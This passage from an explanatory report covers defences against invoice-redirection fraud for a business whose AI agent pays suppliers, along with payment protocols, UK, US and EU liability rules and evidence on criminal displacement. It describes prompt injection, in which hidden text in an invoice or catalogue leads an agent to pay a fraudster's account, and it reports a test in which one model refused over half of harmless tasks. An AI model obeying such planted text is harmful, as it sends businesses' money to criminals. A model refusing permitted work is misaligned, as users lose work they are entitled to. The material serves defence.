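Limits are more reliable if someone other than the agent enforces them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed permissions called mandates. Google published the first version in 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, version 0.2 followed on 28 April 2026 and added support for payments made while the user is absent. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

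Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user first approves a set of conditions on a screen that no language model may control. When the agent later finds something to buy, it signs a mandate for that purchase with its own key and sends the mandate and the approved conditions to the companies that handle the payment. Those companies must use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available conditions, including permitted payees, a maximum payment, a total budget and how often the agent may pay. The wholesaler's finance manager could sign one set of conditions a month, and a deceived agent couldn't raise its own limit.

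Anyone who sets such a limit should test it, because the documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A mix-up between pounds and pence would turn a £1,000 limit into £10 or £100,000.

AP2 offers less protection against redirected payments. Its examples identify a payee by name and website, and an invoice redirection changes neither. The specification tells payment companies to check the payee against the permitted list, but *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that AP2 doesn't enforce payee restrictions. A buyer should find out whether its own provider does.

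Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identify a more basic problem in *Beyond the Mandate*, which is that a signature protects a mandate from later changes but doesn't protect the agent from false information it read before the mandate was signed. An attacker who manipulates a product catalogue or another agent's message can get a properly signed mandate for a purchase the user never wanted. The researchers catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and demonstrated the eight they rated high-risk in at least one type of system. They had to build their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment to attack.

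The wholesaler also pays by bank transfer, but the first version of AP2 supported only cards and similar methods, with bank transfers planned for later. The most useful part of AP2 for the wholesaler may be the rule that a merchant must sign the details of each purchase. If suppliers signed their invoices in the same way, with a key kept outside the mailbox, a fraudster would need more than a lookalike address or a hijacked account to send a convincing invoice. But the wholesaler would have to persuade all its suppliers to do this, including the plumber who sends photographs of handwritten bills.

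Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a shop recognise an approved agent, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own payment credentials. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes as a way to give shops and banks signed evidence of what the user approved. These schemes are still changing. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International were working to make agent protocols compatible, as McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. The card standards body EMVCo has published for comment a draft framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

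Proof of an agent's identity helps against an impostor, but not when the wholesaler's own agent has been misled by a false email, because that agent's credentials are still genuine.

### Decoys and unhelpful replies

Cisco Talos proposed decoy organisations for email providers to monitor, but a single company can use the idea on a smaller scale. The wholesaler could invent a supplier with a payment limit of zero, give it a web page and an entry in the accounts system, and mention it on a public list of partners. Any request to change the supplier's bank details would be fraudulent, so nobody would have to judge how convincing the email looks.

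The request will also contain an account number. The wholesaler can give this number to its bank before anyone has paid into the account, and check whether any real supplier has recently asked to use that account.

Decoys catch criminals who work through lists of suppliers, but not a criminal who has hijacked one real supplier's mailbox, because he has no reason to write about any other supplier.

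A criminal who tests the agent will learn from its replies. Hartel and Junger recount how a large internet provider's system for blocking illegal sites leaked its blocklist, so offenders could check which sites were on it and take evasive action. An agent that replies "the name on the letterhead doesn't match our records" helps criminals in the same way. It should send one standard answer to every request to change details, and refer a supplier to a person after, say, three requests in a week. An honest supplier who has mistyped a number will find the standard answer annoying, so it should include a phone number.

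### What a person should approve

Human approval adds only delay if the approver is tired and approves everything. There is little direct evidence on how quickly finance staff tire of approving an agent's payments, but most of the payments they review will be genuine. The wholesaler pays 4,800 invoices a year. If ten of them are fraudulent and the manager has to approve every payment, he will see 479 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

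An automatic warning may not solve this. Suppose the software flags nine of the ten frauds but also 5% of the genuine payments. The manager then gets about 240 false alarms a year, or 27 for every fraud the software catches, and will probably learn to dismiss the warnings.

Tests of agents suggest false alarms are a serious problem. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced completed work so much partly because they removed harmless text the agent needed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. They suspect it associated the test environment with attacks, so it may refuse far less in an ordinary office. A company whose agent refused half its invoices would soon loosen the settings, perhaps too far.

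Human checks are more useful where fraud makes up a larger share of requests. If ten of the 50 requests to change bank details that the wholesaler gets each year are fraudulent, an employee who phones to check all of them will catch a fraud every month or two, and so has a good reason to keep phoning.

The manager should still approve large payments, but his list needs more information. Beside the £40,000 invoice, it should show that the account number changed six days ago, who phoned the supplier, and whether the second contact has replied. The payment system should produce this list directly from its records, because if the agent wrote it, the hidden text that fooled the agent could also cause it to leave out the account change.

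### Honest suppliers

Nearly all the people these measures delay will be honest. A supplier whose bank has closed its old account can't wait for three weeks of checks, and a small firm may need the money to pay wages on Friday. The £3,000 cap is also awkward for a new supplier that delivers every day and sends many small invoices.

The wholesaler can spare most of them by phoning on the day a request arrives, because the two-day hold will then usually end before the invoice is due. In urgent cases, the manager can release the payment early after speaking to the second contact. He shouldn't release it merely because the email says it is urgent, since criminals also claim urgency.

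A simple form for changing account details also helps. If the supplier agreement requires every account change to go through the form and be followed by a phone call, real suppliers know what to expect, and an ordinary email about a new bank looks out of place. The call is still necessary because a criminal can fill in the form too.

The procedure is still hard to follow with some suppliers. A one-person supplier may have no second contact, and a supplier in another time zone may take two days to reach by phone. The wholesaler could test the procedure on its ten smallest suppliers first, because they are the most likely to suffer from a delay and the least likely to complain to a customer they depend on.

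### The burden on the victim

A critic could accept all of this and still object that the measures burden the wrong people. The wholesaler has to make the calls and its suppliers have to wait for their money, while the fraud group can still write to someone else.

Supporters of situational prevention concede that it doesn't change what people want. The textbook *Crime Prevention* compares it to providing fewer places to smoke or requiring stricter credit checks, which are believed to change what people do anyway. The book adds that easy opportunities had encouraged the behaviour in the first place. A process that moves £40,000 on the basis of an email is such an opportunity. The theft is still entirely the criminal's fault, but the wholesaler is the one that can change the process.

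Clarke had trouble finding enough case studies for the first edition of his book on situational crime prevention, but five years later he had 23 for the second. This is some evidence that the approach works without reforming offenders, although a collection of successes can't show how often it fails.

Prevention can work alongside punishment. A decoy can give the police a mule's account number while the mule is still using the account. But the police may need months to find a group abroad, if they find it at all, and the wholesaler needs to protect the payments it makes this week.

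The critic has a stronger argument about how the work is shared. Thousands of companies may buy the same agent, and it makes little sense for each to discover separately that the agent can edit bank details. The vendor could turn that permission off by default.

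## Deciding who must act and who bears the loss

The vendor may not change the default, because it loses little when a criminal defrauds one of its customers. An agent that can update bank details from the first day is also easier to sell. Police face the same problem with motels and bars, where the person who could easily prevent a crime often doesn't suffer from it.

### Controllers and those who influence them

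Routine activity theory originally had one protective figure, the guardian. Later versions added the manager and the handler. *Super Controllers* (Sampson and Eck, 2008), a talk for police and other practitioners, calls all three controllers. A manager owns or works at the place where the crime happens, and cares about crime only as far as it interferes with running the place. A handler has an emotional bond with the offender and wants to keep him out of trouble. One effective controller can be enough to prevent a crime, or at least make it less likely.

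Controllers often have the means to act but don't use them. In one of the talk's examples, a motel manager says head office won't let him ask prostitutes' customers for identification. Sampson, Eck and Dunham (2010), in *Super Controllers and Crime Prevention*, use the term super controllers for those who can make controllers act. Super controllers work indirectly. For example, an insurer can threaten to raise a car rental company's premiums unless fewer of its cars disappear, without ever dealing with a thief. In Oakland, California, a police officer sued Motel 6's corporate office to stop drug dealing and prostitution at one of its motels.

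The table applies these roles to the wholesaler's payments. Sampson and Eck define a place as a physical location, so treating a mailbox as one relies on Miró-Llinares and Moneva's argument about cyber places.

| Party | What it controls | Role | Who can make it act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | The agent's permissions, phone checks | Guardian of the money, manager of its own inbox | Its insurer, its bank |
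| Agent developer | Default permissions, resistance to hidden text | Manager of the software | Large customers, courts, regulators |
| Supplier's email provider | Login security, warnings about forwarding rules | Manager of the mailbox | Business customers, regulators |
| Sending bank | Payee name check, delays | Guardian of the money | Payment regulator |
| Receiving bank | Who may open an account, when to freeze it | Manager of the mule account | Payment regulator |
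| Payment regulator | Rules on checks and refunds | Super controller | Parliament, courts |

The table lists no handler because the wholesaler will never meet the friends or family of a fraud group abroad. A mule, however, may have a handler whom a bank can reach. A mother who asks why her student son has just received £40,000 might stop him from passing it on, so a bank's warnings about mule accounts could usefully address parents as well as students.

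The wholesaler controls only the first row. It can't see who logged in to its supplier's mailbox or who opened the account that received its money. It can refuse to renew its contract with the agent's developer, but losing one customer won't worry a large software company. An insurer that covers hundreds of the developer's customers has more influence, especially if it charges more for agents that can edit bank details.

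### A payment that nobody approved

Banks' incentive to act depends partly on whether they have to refund the money. In RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), Arzu Abbasova describes a hypothetical microbusiness that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives the agent new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner hasn't clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

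UK law offers two ways to recover the money. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, but the payer can consent in advance without approving each transaction. The owner knowingly let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue that he authorised this payment.

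He can reply that he agreed to pay his suppliers, not a recipient named in a hidden sentence. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts from broader authority to choose recipients. The rules don't make clear which a customer grants by setting up an agent. A business should therefore put the narrower authority in writing and, if it can, have its bank enforce it through a list of approved accounts. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the bank sees a valid login and an ordinary payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

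The courts are unlikely to help much. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked her into giving it. The bank must make inquiries if it has reason to suspect that someone acting for the customer is cheating her, but the judges had dishonest people in mind, such as a company director who steals from the company. An AI agent that follows the instructions in an invoice isn't stealing, and software can't be an agent in the legal sense.

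The second route is mandatory reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, which began in October 2024. It covers payments the victim authorised, so a bank can't refuse a claim on the ground that the victim consented. However, the rules define the fraud as one in which a criminal uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", a term that includes microenterprises. Abbasova points out that this leaves unclear what happens when the criminal manipulates software.

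The owner's best argument is probably that the fraudster deceived the business, which used the agent to read its email. The bank can answer that nobody at the business believed anything false, because nobody read the invoice. If the owner had opened the same email and paid the account himself, he would have had a straightforward claim. It is hard to see why the banks should owe him less because his software opened it, but the wording gives them a reason to refuse.

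A bank can reject a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning about the payment. Negligence is harder to judge when an AI agent receives the warning. Suppose the payee name check shows that the account belongs to someone else, and the agent pays anyway. The agent's owner never saw the warning, but he chose to let software handle the bank's warnings. A business can avoid this dispute by blocking any payment that fails the name check until a person has reviewed it.

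### Who can claim in Britain

The reimbursement rule covers transfers between UK accounts made through Faster Payments or CHAPS, Britain's main systems for sending money between banks. Consumers, microenterprises and small charities can claim up to £85,000, and must claim within 13 months of the last payment to the fraudster. The bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer is vulnerable. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before this rule, the receiving bank had less reason to care about a mule account, because the victim was another bank's customer.

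A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The wholesaler is probably too big, since it pays 4,800 invoices a year, some for £40,000. If so, it can only argue that the payment was unauthorised. The 2017 regulations also let banks and larger businesses agree to drop some of the protections, including the bank's duty to prove that a disputed payment was properly authenticated. The finance manager should check the bank's terms for this before giving an agent access to the account.

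### American and European rules

American law separates consumers from businesses more sharply. Most business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Who bears the loss depends first on whether the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss even if it never authorised the payment. The bank bears the loss instead if the customer can prove that the criminal got in without using the customer's staff, its systems or information from a source it controlled.

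When an agent obeys a false invoice, the bank will normally pass this test, because the agent logs in with the company's real credentials and the order comes from the company's own system. The company's refusal of stronger security can also count against it. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), criminals stole $440,000 from a company that had declined the bank's offer to require two people to approve each transfer, and the federal appeals court ruled for the bank. A company that turns down a second approver because its agent works faster without one would be in much the same position.

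The receiving bank is also fairly safe from liability. Studco, a building products company, paid more than $550,000 to a fraudster who posed as a steel supplier and emailed new bank details. The name on the payments didn't match the account. A trial court ordered the credit union that held the account to pay, but an appeals court reversed the main finding in 2025, because Article 4A lets a receiving bank rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number don't match. This gives banks an incentive not to check. The British rule makes the receiving bank pay half whether it knew or not, but only for victims small enough to qualify.

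The European Union has done more to require the check itself. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer, and a bank that fails to do so may have to refund a misdirected payment. But business customers can opt out when they submit many payments as one batch, and a company might well have its agent pay suppliers this way. Opting out would save a little time but could expose the company to large losses from misdirected payments.

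Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Its main rules don't yet apply in December 2026, because payment companies get a transition period. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by a criminal posing as their bank, and online platforms may have to compensate banks if they leave reported fraudulent content up. The refund doesn't cover customers deceived by a criminal posing as a supplier. The agreement still spreads some of the cost beyond the banks, whereas under the British rule email providers and agent developers pay nothing, even when their products made the fraud easy.

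### What the banks have asked for

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for AI shopping agents. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers liked the idea of shopping agents but were unsure who would help them if an agent overspent or paid a fraudster. The banks also warned that agents could type card details directly into websites or steer shoppers towards payment methods that offer less protection.

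They want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want shoppers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds a request for an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the agent had, and what happened before and after payment.

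That record would be just as useful in a dispute over a supplier payment. It could show that the owner had authorised payments only to verified accounts, and that the agent took the new account number from an invoice. But the record would only establish what happened, and the banks do not say in their published requests who should then bear the loss.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees an international system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing legal frameworks can allocate liability but lack a practical way to prove what authority an agent had. GLEIF would benefit from demand for identity systems, but it is right that many disputes will depend on proof. Abbasova's case is harder because, even with a perfect record, a court would still have to decide whether a criminal can deceive a consumer by deceiving her software.

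Several American banks have set rules on AI agents that favour the banks. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and that Bank of America is restricting them while it works out who is liable. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. In November Citi changed its online terms so that anything an outside agent does with a customer's access counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. Song (2026), in the Korean article *Citibank: Customers Liable Even if an AI Agent Is Hacked*, lists PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo among the other banks changing their terms. California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses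 on Customers* (2026).

### Does making someone pay prevent fraud?

The case for putting losses on banks and vendors is that they can prevent fraud more cheaply than their customers can. *Crime Place and Pollution* (Eck and Eck, 2012) compares a badly run motel or bar to a factory that pollutes a river, because the owner keeps the income while other people suffer the harm. A regulator can require particular precautions or penalise bad results. Chula Vista, California, took the second approach by making motels' annual permits depend partly on how often people called the police to them. Calls fell by about half, although the police were also working with the motels in other ways.

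*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the security engineer Ross Anderson, offers older evidence from banking. It compares how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. A comparison between countries can't rule out other explanations. The cases also differ because cardholders could do nothing about the security of a cash machine, whereas the wholesaler can do a great deal about its agent.

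This is why the opposing argument, that refunds make customers careless, deserves more weight for businesses than for individuals. There is little direct evidence that individuals become careless, and they would still face the shock of losing their savings and the risk that the bank refuses the claim. A company can calculate whether a precaution saves it money. In the earlier example, fraudulent changes of bank details cost an average of £8,000 a year. If the company qualified for reimbursement and the banks refunded everything except £100 a claim, its expected loss would fall to £20 a year, and it would save money by giving up the ten hours of phone calls.

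The banks would be paying the other £7,980, so they would want those calls to continue. They could make the calls a condition of letting an agent use the account, which would make the banks super controllers of their own customers. Or they could keep agents out, as the American banks did. That would prevent these frauds but also deny the service to companies that use it safely.

Reimbursement also leaves the criminal with the stolen money, because the banks pay the refund. Criminals earn less only if the prospect of paying refunds leads banks to stop more transfers or close more mule accounts. Criminals can still switch to payments that the reimbursement policy doesn't cover. The UK regulator commissioned an independent evaluation of the policy.

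A sensible rule would divide the loss according to what each party could have done to prevent it. The banks would refund a company that paid only accounts it had confirmed by phone, and would share the cost with the developer if hidden text had got past the agent's safeguards. A company that had let its agent edit bank details against the developer's advice would bear its own loss. If the developer had turned that permission on by default without warning the company, the developer would pay most of the loss. Developers' contracts often limit their liability, so a small customer that asks for a term making the developer pay will rarely get it. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved. It looks to the Mills Review, the Financial Conduct Authority's study of AI in retail finance,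 to address the question. Until liability is settled, the wholesaler should assume that it will bear the whole £40,000.

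## Forecasting where offenders will move

If the wholesaler starts phoning every supplier that changes its bank details, a criminal who relied on emailed requests might give up. He might instead write to another company or invent a supplier of his own. Criminologists call this displacement, which means that offenders move to another target, method, time, place or offence after a measure blocks the first. A company that can guess what he will try next can guard against it in advance.

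### Kinds of displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes five forms of displacement, and all five can occur in supplier payment fraud. A criminal can change the time by sending his request on a Friday night, when nobody is there to phone the supplier. He can change the place by turning to companies in a country where banks don't compare names with account numbers. He can change the target by picking another company with weaker checks, or the method by asking the wholesaler to update the supplier's phone number before he asks it to change the bank details. He can also change the offence by sending invoices for goods that nobody ordered instead of redirecting payments for real debts.

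Some lists add a sixth form of displacement, in which new offenders take over from those the police have arrested. The Center regards this as replacement, because no existing offender has moved. The distinction matters little to the wholesaler, because it will get the same email from either group.

Displacement can still leave people better off. If a group that used to steal £40,000 at a time can now steal only £900, most victims would accept the exchange. The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets that a measure doesn't directly protect. For example, if the wholesaler gives its bank the account number from a fraudulent request and the mule's bank closes the account, the criminal can no longer use it against anyone else.

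### How often crime moves

The standard evidence comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that had looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits, often in several ways. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion* gives the results for each kind.

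| Kind | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The near-tie in the bottom row, which people often cite as proof that prevention spreads as much good as harm, depends on the top row. In the 300 observations that concern anything other than place, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%. A change of place is also the kind of move that matters least to an offender who works by email.

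According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a weak standard, and the percentages are best treated as a general guide. The evaluations mostly looked for these effects in the streets around a project for a short time afterwards, so they could easily have missed offenders who went further away or took a year to adapt.

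The percentages also measure only how often crime moved, not how much of it did. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to estimate the amount, Guerette and Bowers found that displacement was only partial. For example, when one scheme blocked access to the backs of houses, burglars began to use front doors more, though not immediately, and burglary in the area still fell substantially.

Nearly all of this research concerns physical crime, and some of the reasons burglars stay put don't apply to fraud. A burglar knows the streets around his home and work, and finding new ones takes effort. Many burglars also act on impulse. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, fewer than half said they would look for another target after being thwarted.

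Guerette names three factors that determine how much crime moves: the offender's motivation, his familiarity with the alternatives, and the opportunities available. Motivation and opportunity make a fraud group likely to move. It may have mules and hackers to pay, so it is unlikely to give up after one failure, and it can reach thousands of other companies remotely. The main limit is its lack of familiarity with other kinds of fraud. A group that is good at hijacking mailboxes and writing to accounts departments doesn't necessarily know how to run a fake investment fund.

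The evidence from physical crime therefore suggests that displacement isn't inevitable and is rarely complete, but it doesn't support using 26% as the chance that a fraud group will move. A better working assumption is that the group will make the smallest change that still gets it paid. Payment fraud offers some chances to check this.

### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip is much harder to copy because it holds a secret key and uses it to produce a new code for each purchase. Britain moved to chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s. The chip did not protect purchases made by phone or online, where the customer only had to supply the details printed on the card.

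The table shows British losses to counterfeit cards and to remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details by phone, post or internet. The figures up to 2008 are from APACS, then the payments industry's trade body, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*, The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005) and the trade magazine Electronic Payments International. Later figures are from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' current trade body. The 2003 figure for remote purchases is calculated from growth in 2004.

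| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | £110.6m | about £122m |
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Criminals seem to have given up copying cards and gone online. In the first half of 2005, remote purchase fraud rose 29% from a year earlier to £90.6 million, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reported that APACS believed, even at this early stage, that chip cards had forced fraudsters to move.

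But remote purchase fraud had already grown by 24% in 2004, before chip and PIN was in general use, and APACS linked that rise to the growing number of businesses selling by phone, fax and internet. If the fraud had kept growing at that rate, losses in the first half of 2005 would have been about £87 million. That would leave only £3.5 million of the £20.4 million increase to attribute to chip cards. One year's growth is a weak basis for a projection, so the true share could be much larger or zero.

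Even if chip cards caused the whole £20.4 million, they were still worth having, because all other card fraud fell by £53.6 million over the same period.

According to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, remote purchase fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Fraud per pound spent online therefore fell by almost half, though the comparison is loose because the fraud figure also includes phone and mail orders. The falling rate doesn't rule out displacement, because it might have fallen further without chip cards. This is hard to test because all the British banks switched at about the same time, leaving no unchanged banks for comparison.

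Americans had the same argument a decade later. The Kansas City Fed explains that from October 2015, an American shop without a chip terminal became liable for fraud that a chip would have prevented. Many people expected criminals to move online, and King (2019), in *Future of US Fraud in Post-EMV Environment*, projected what would happen from the experience of countries that had switched earlier, including France and Australia. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* says merchants and card networks disagreed about whether the switch caused the rise in online fraud, which seemed to have begun before many shops had the new terminals. Both sides had money at stake, since merchants had to pay for the terminals and the networks had promoted them. American Banker's *EMV's counterintuitive effect on fraud trends* attributes the rise to the growth of online shopping and to data breaches.

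The evidence for displacement to other places is much better. Counterfeit losses rose at first, by 46% in 2007 and 18% in 2008. The Global Treasurer reports that the vast majority came from criminals who copied British cards and used the duplicates in countries without chip and PIN. This was possible because British cards still had a magnetic stripe, which foreign cash machines accepted. Growth in online shopping can't explain this rise. Losses fell once other countries adopted chips, and by 2025 they were 97% below the 2008 level.

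These criminals changed about as little as they could. They stole the same data and made the same fake cards, but used them at foreign cash machines. The wholesaler's equivalent of the foreign cash machine is any part of its business that still accepts a new account number based on an email. Customer refunds and staff expenses are obvious places to look.

The average theft in remote purchase fraud has since fallen from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, and criminals have responded by stealing more often. Cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely moved. UK Finance attributes the smaller thefts to extra checks such as one-time passcodes, which criminals now have to trick customers into revealing.

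### Payee name checks

For years British banks routed payments by sort code and account number and ignored the payee's name. If a company entered its supplier's name with a criminal's account number, the money went to the criminal and the company got no warning. To catch such mismatches, a payee name check runs when the payer enters the details. The paying bank asks the receiving bank whether the name belongs to the account, and shows the payer whether it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The payer can usually still send the payment if the name doesn't match.

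The largest British banks began offering the check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2019. Regulators extended it to more firms in 2023 and 2024, and it now covers about 99% of Faster Payments transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

The name check works against some frauds and not others, which makes it a useful test of displacement. UK Finance divides authorised push payment fraud into two categories that match this difference. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine payee but the money goes to a criminal. This includes invoice fraud, fake chief executives, and criminals posing as banks, police or other organisations. In malicious payee fraud, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, who turns out to be a fraudster. This includes purchase, investment,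 romance and advance fee scams. A name check does little against these scams, because a fraudster who opens an account in his own name gets a match.

The table adds up UK Finance's loss figures for each group. The last column is invoice and mandate fraud against business accounts, which is part of the redirection total.

| Year | Redirected payments | Fraudulent payees | Business invoice fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
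| 2020 | £220.3m | £200.5m | £43.6m |
| 2021 | £284.2m | £298.8m | £36.8m |
| 2022 | £240.5m | £244.6m | £34.5m |
| 2023 | £198.1m | £261.5m | £35.0m |
| 2024 | £160.1m | £323.9m | £32.3m |
| 2025 | £139.3m | £437.2m | £28.0m |

Between 2020 and 2025, losses to redirection fell by £81 million, while losses to fraudulent payees rose by £237 million. Displacement can't explain all of the rise unless the offenders who switched stole almost three times as much as before. Nearly half of the rise came from investment scams. UK Finance records a fraud when the bank confirms it, and many victims of investment scams take a year or more to realise what has happened, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began well before the latest checks.

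These frauds also require different skills. A romance scam takes months of messages, and its victims make an average of 9.7 payments. A criminal who used to intercept solicitors' emails could learn to run one, but he has other options that would require less change.

Name checks may not fully explain the fall in redirection either. Losses rose in 2021, after the largest banks had introduced the checks. UK Finance attributes the decline in police and bank impersonation mainly to advertising campaigns and warnings shown during payment.

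The pattern for businesses is different. Their redirection losses fell by £15.8 million between 2020 and 2025, while their losses to fraudulent payees rose by £18.0 million. The total hardly changed, at £73.3 million in 2020 and £75.6 million in 2025. These figures are consistent with nearly complete displacement, but about two thirds of the rise came from investment scams, which had only 290 business victims in 2025, so a few big cases could account for most of it. Purchase scams, which are closer to the fake supplier fraud that should worry the wholesaler, cost businesses £4.8 million more in 2025 than in 2020. That would offset less than a third of the fall in invoice fraud losses.

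Businesses lost less to invoice fraud in 2025 than in 2020 because the number of cases fell from 1,818 to 1,217, while the average loss per case stayed close to £23,000. Until 2024, each case involved between 1.3 and 1.5 payments on average. In 2025 this rose to 1.7, and the average payment fell from about £17,000 to £13,000. Criminals may have begun to split their thefts to avoid attention, or victims may have taken longer to notice and paid a second invoice into the same account.

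Between 2022 and 2025, British businesses' losses to invoice fraud fell by 19%, while the business email compromise (BEC) losses reported to the FBI rose by 11%. American law generally lets a receiving bank rely on the account number alone, so this contrast is what one would expect if name checks work. It isn't proof, because BEC is a broader category and the FBI counts victims' complaints, whereas UK Finance counts cases that banks have confirmed. Some groups may also have switched from British companies to American ones, which would make name checks look more effective than they are. But such groups can't have contributed much to the American rise, because British losses fell by only £6.5 million while American losses grew by about $305 million.

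### Payments outside the refund rules

Name checks block a particular method of fraud, while mandatory reimbursement gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. The reimbursement requirement doesn't cover transfers between accounts at the same bank or payments to accounts abroad. If banks concentrate on the payments they have to reimburse, criminals should find the exempt ones easier to use.

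| Payment type | Fraudulent payments, 2024 | Fraudulent payments, 2025 | Change | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | 414,878 | 486,050 | +17% | £384.2m | £460.9m |
| Within one bank | 4,868 | 17,959 | +269% | £6.7m | £9.2m |
| International | 5,983 | 12,312 | +106% | £49.9m | £69.6m |

The 269% rise in the number of payments within the same bank is probably one of the least important figures in UK Finance's report, although it is the most striking. Losses from these payments rose by only £2.5 million, and the average payment fell from about £1,400 to £500. The figures count payments rather than victims, and one victim can make several payments. A change in how one large bank records its cases could also account for much of the increase.

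International payments deserve more attention because they were already large and losses on them grew by almost £20 million in a year. Accounts abroad attract criminals because the British name check doesn't cover them. There is also no British bank that has to pay half the refund for having opened the account, but criminals don't care who refunds the victim, so this gap in the rules matters to them only if banks check these payments less carefully.

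### What the Frontier evaluation found

UK Finance reported that fraud over Faster Payments rose by 20% in 2025, the first full year of mandatory reimbursement. Frontier Economics concluded that fraud over the same system had fallen by 21%. Both figures can be right because the two organisations date the fraud differently.

UK Finance counts each fraud in the year the bank closes the case. Frontier used the payment date and counted only frauds that victims reported within six months, so that recent and earlier months had the same time to accumulate reports. Frontier took monthly data from 19 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments transactions and scaled it up to the whole market. When it grouped its data by claim date instead, it found nearly the same rise as UK Finance.

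The evaluation divided the data into three periods. April to December 2023 was the baseline. Frontier treated January to September 2024 as a separate transition period because banks knew the final rules by then and had begun to prepare. The period after the policy ran from October 2024 to September 2025. A regression estimated the difference in monthly losses between the last period and the baseline, adjusting for June to September because fraud peaks every summer. The difference was £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. Starting the transition period three months earlier or later changed the monthly figure to £7.0 million or £5.5 million, respectively.

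A before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the fall, so Frontier checked whether the banks with the most to lose had improved the most, and found that they had. The five firms whose customers' accounts had received the most fraud, relative to the firm's size, cut it by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the least, the changes were much smaller and some firms made no progress.

Frontier takes this as a sign that the policy worked, and it probably is. But some of the pattern would have appeared without the policy, because a firm with an exceptionally bad 2023 was likely to have a better 2025 through regression to the mean. Cuts of up to 94% look too large to be explained by this alone.

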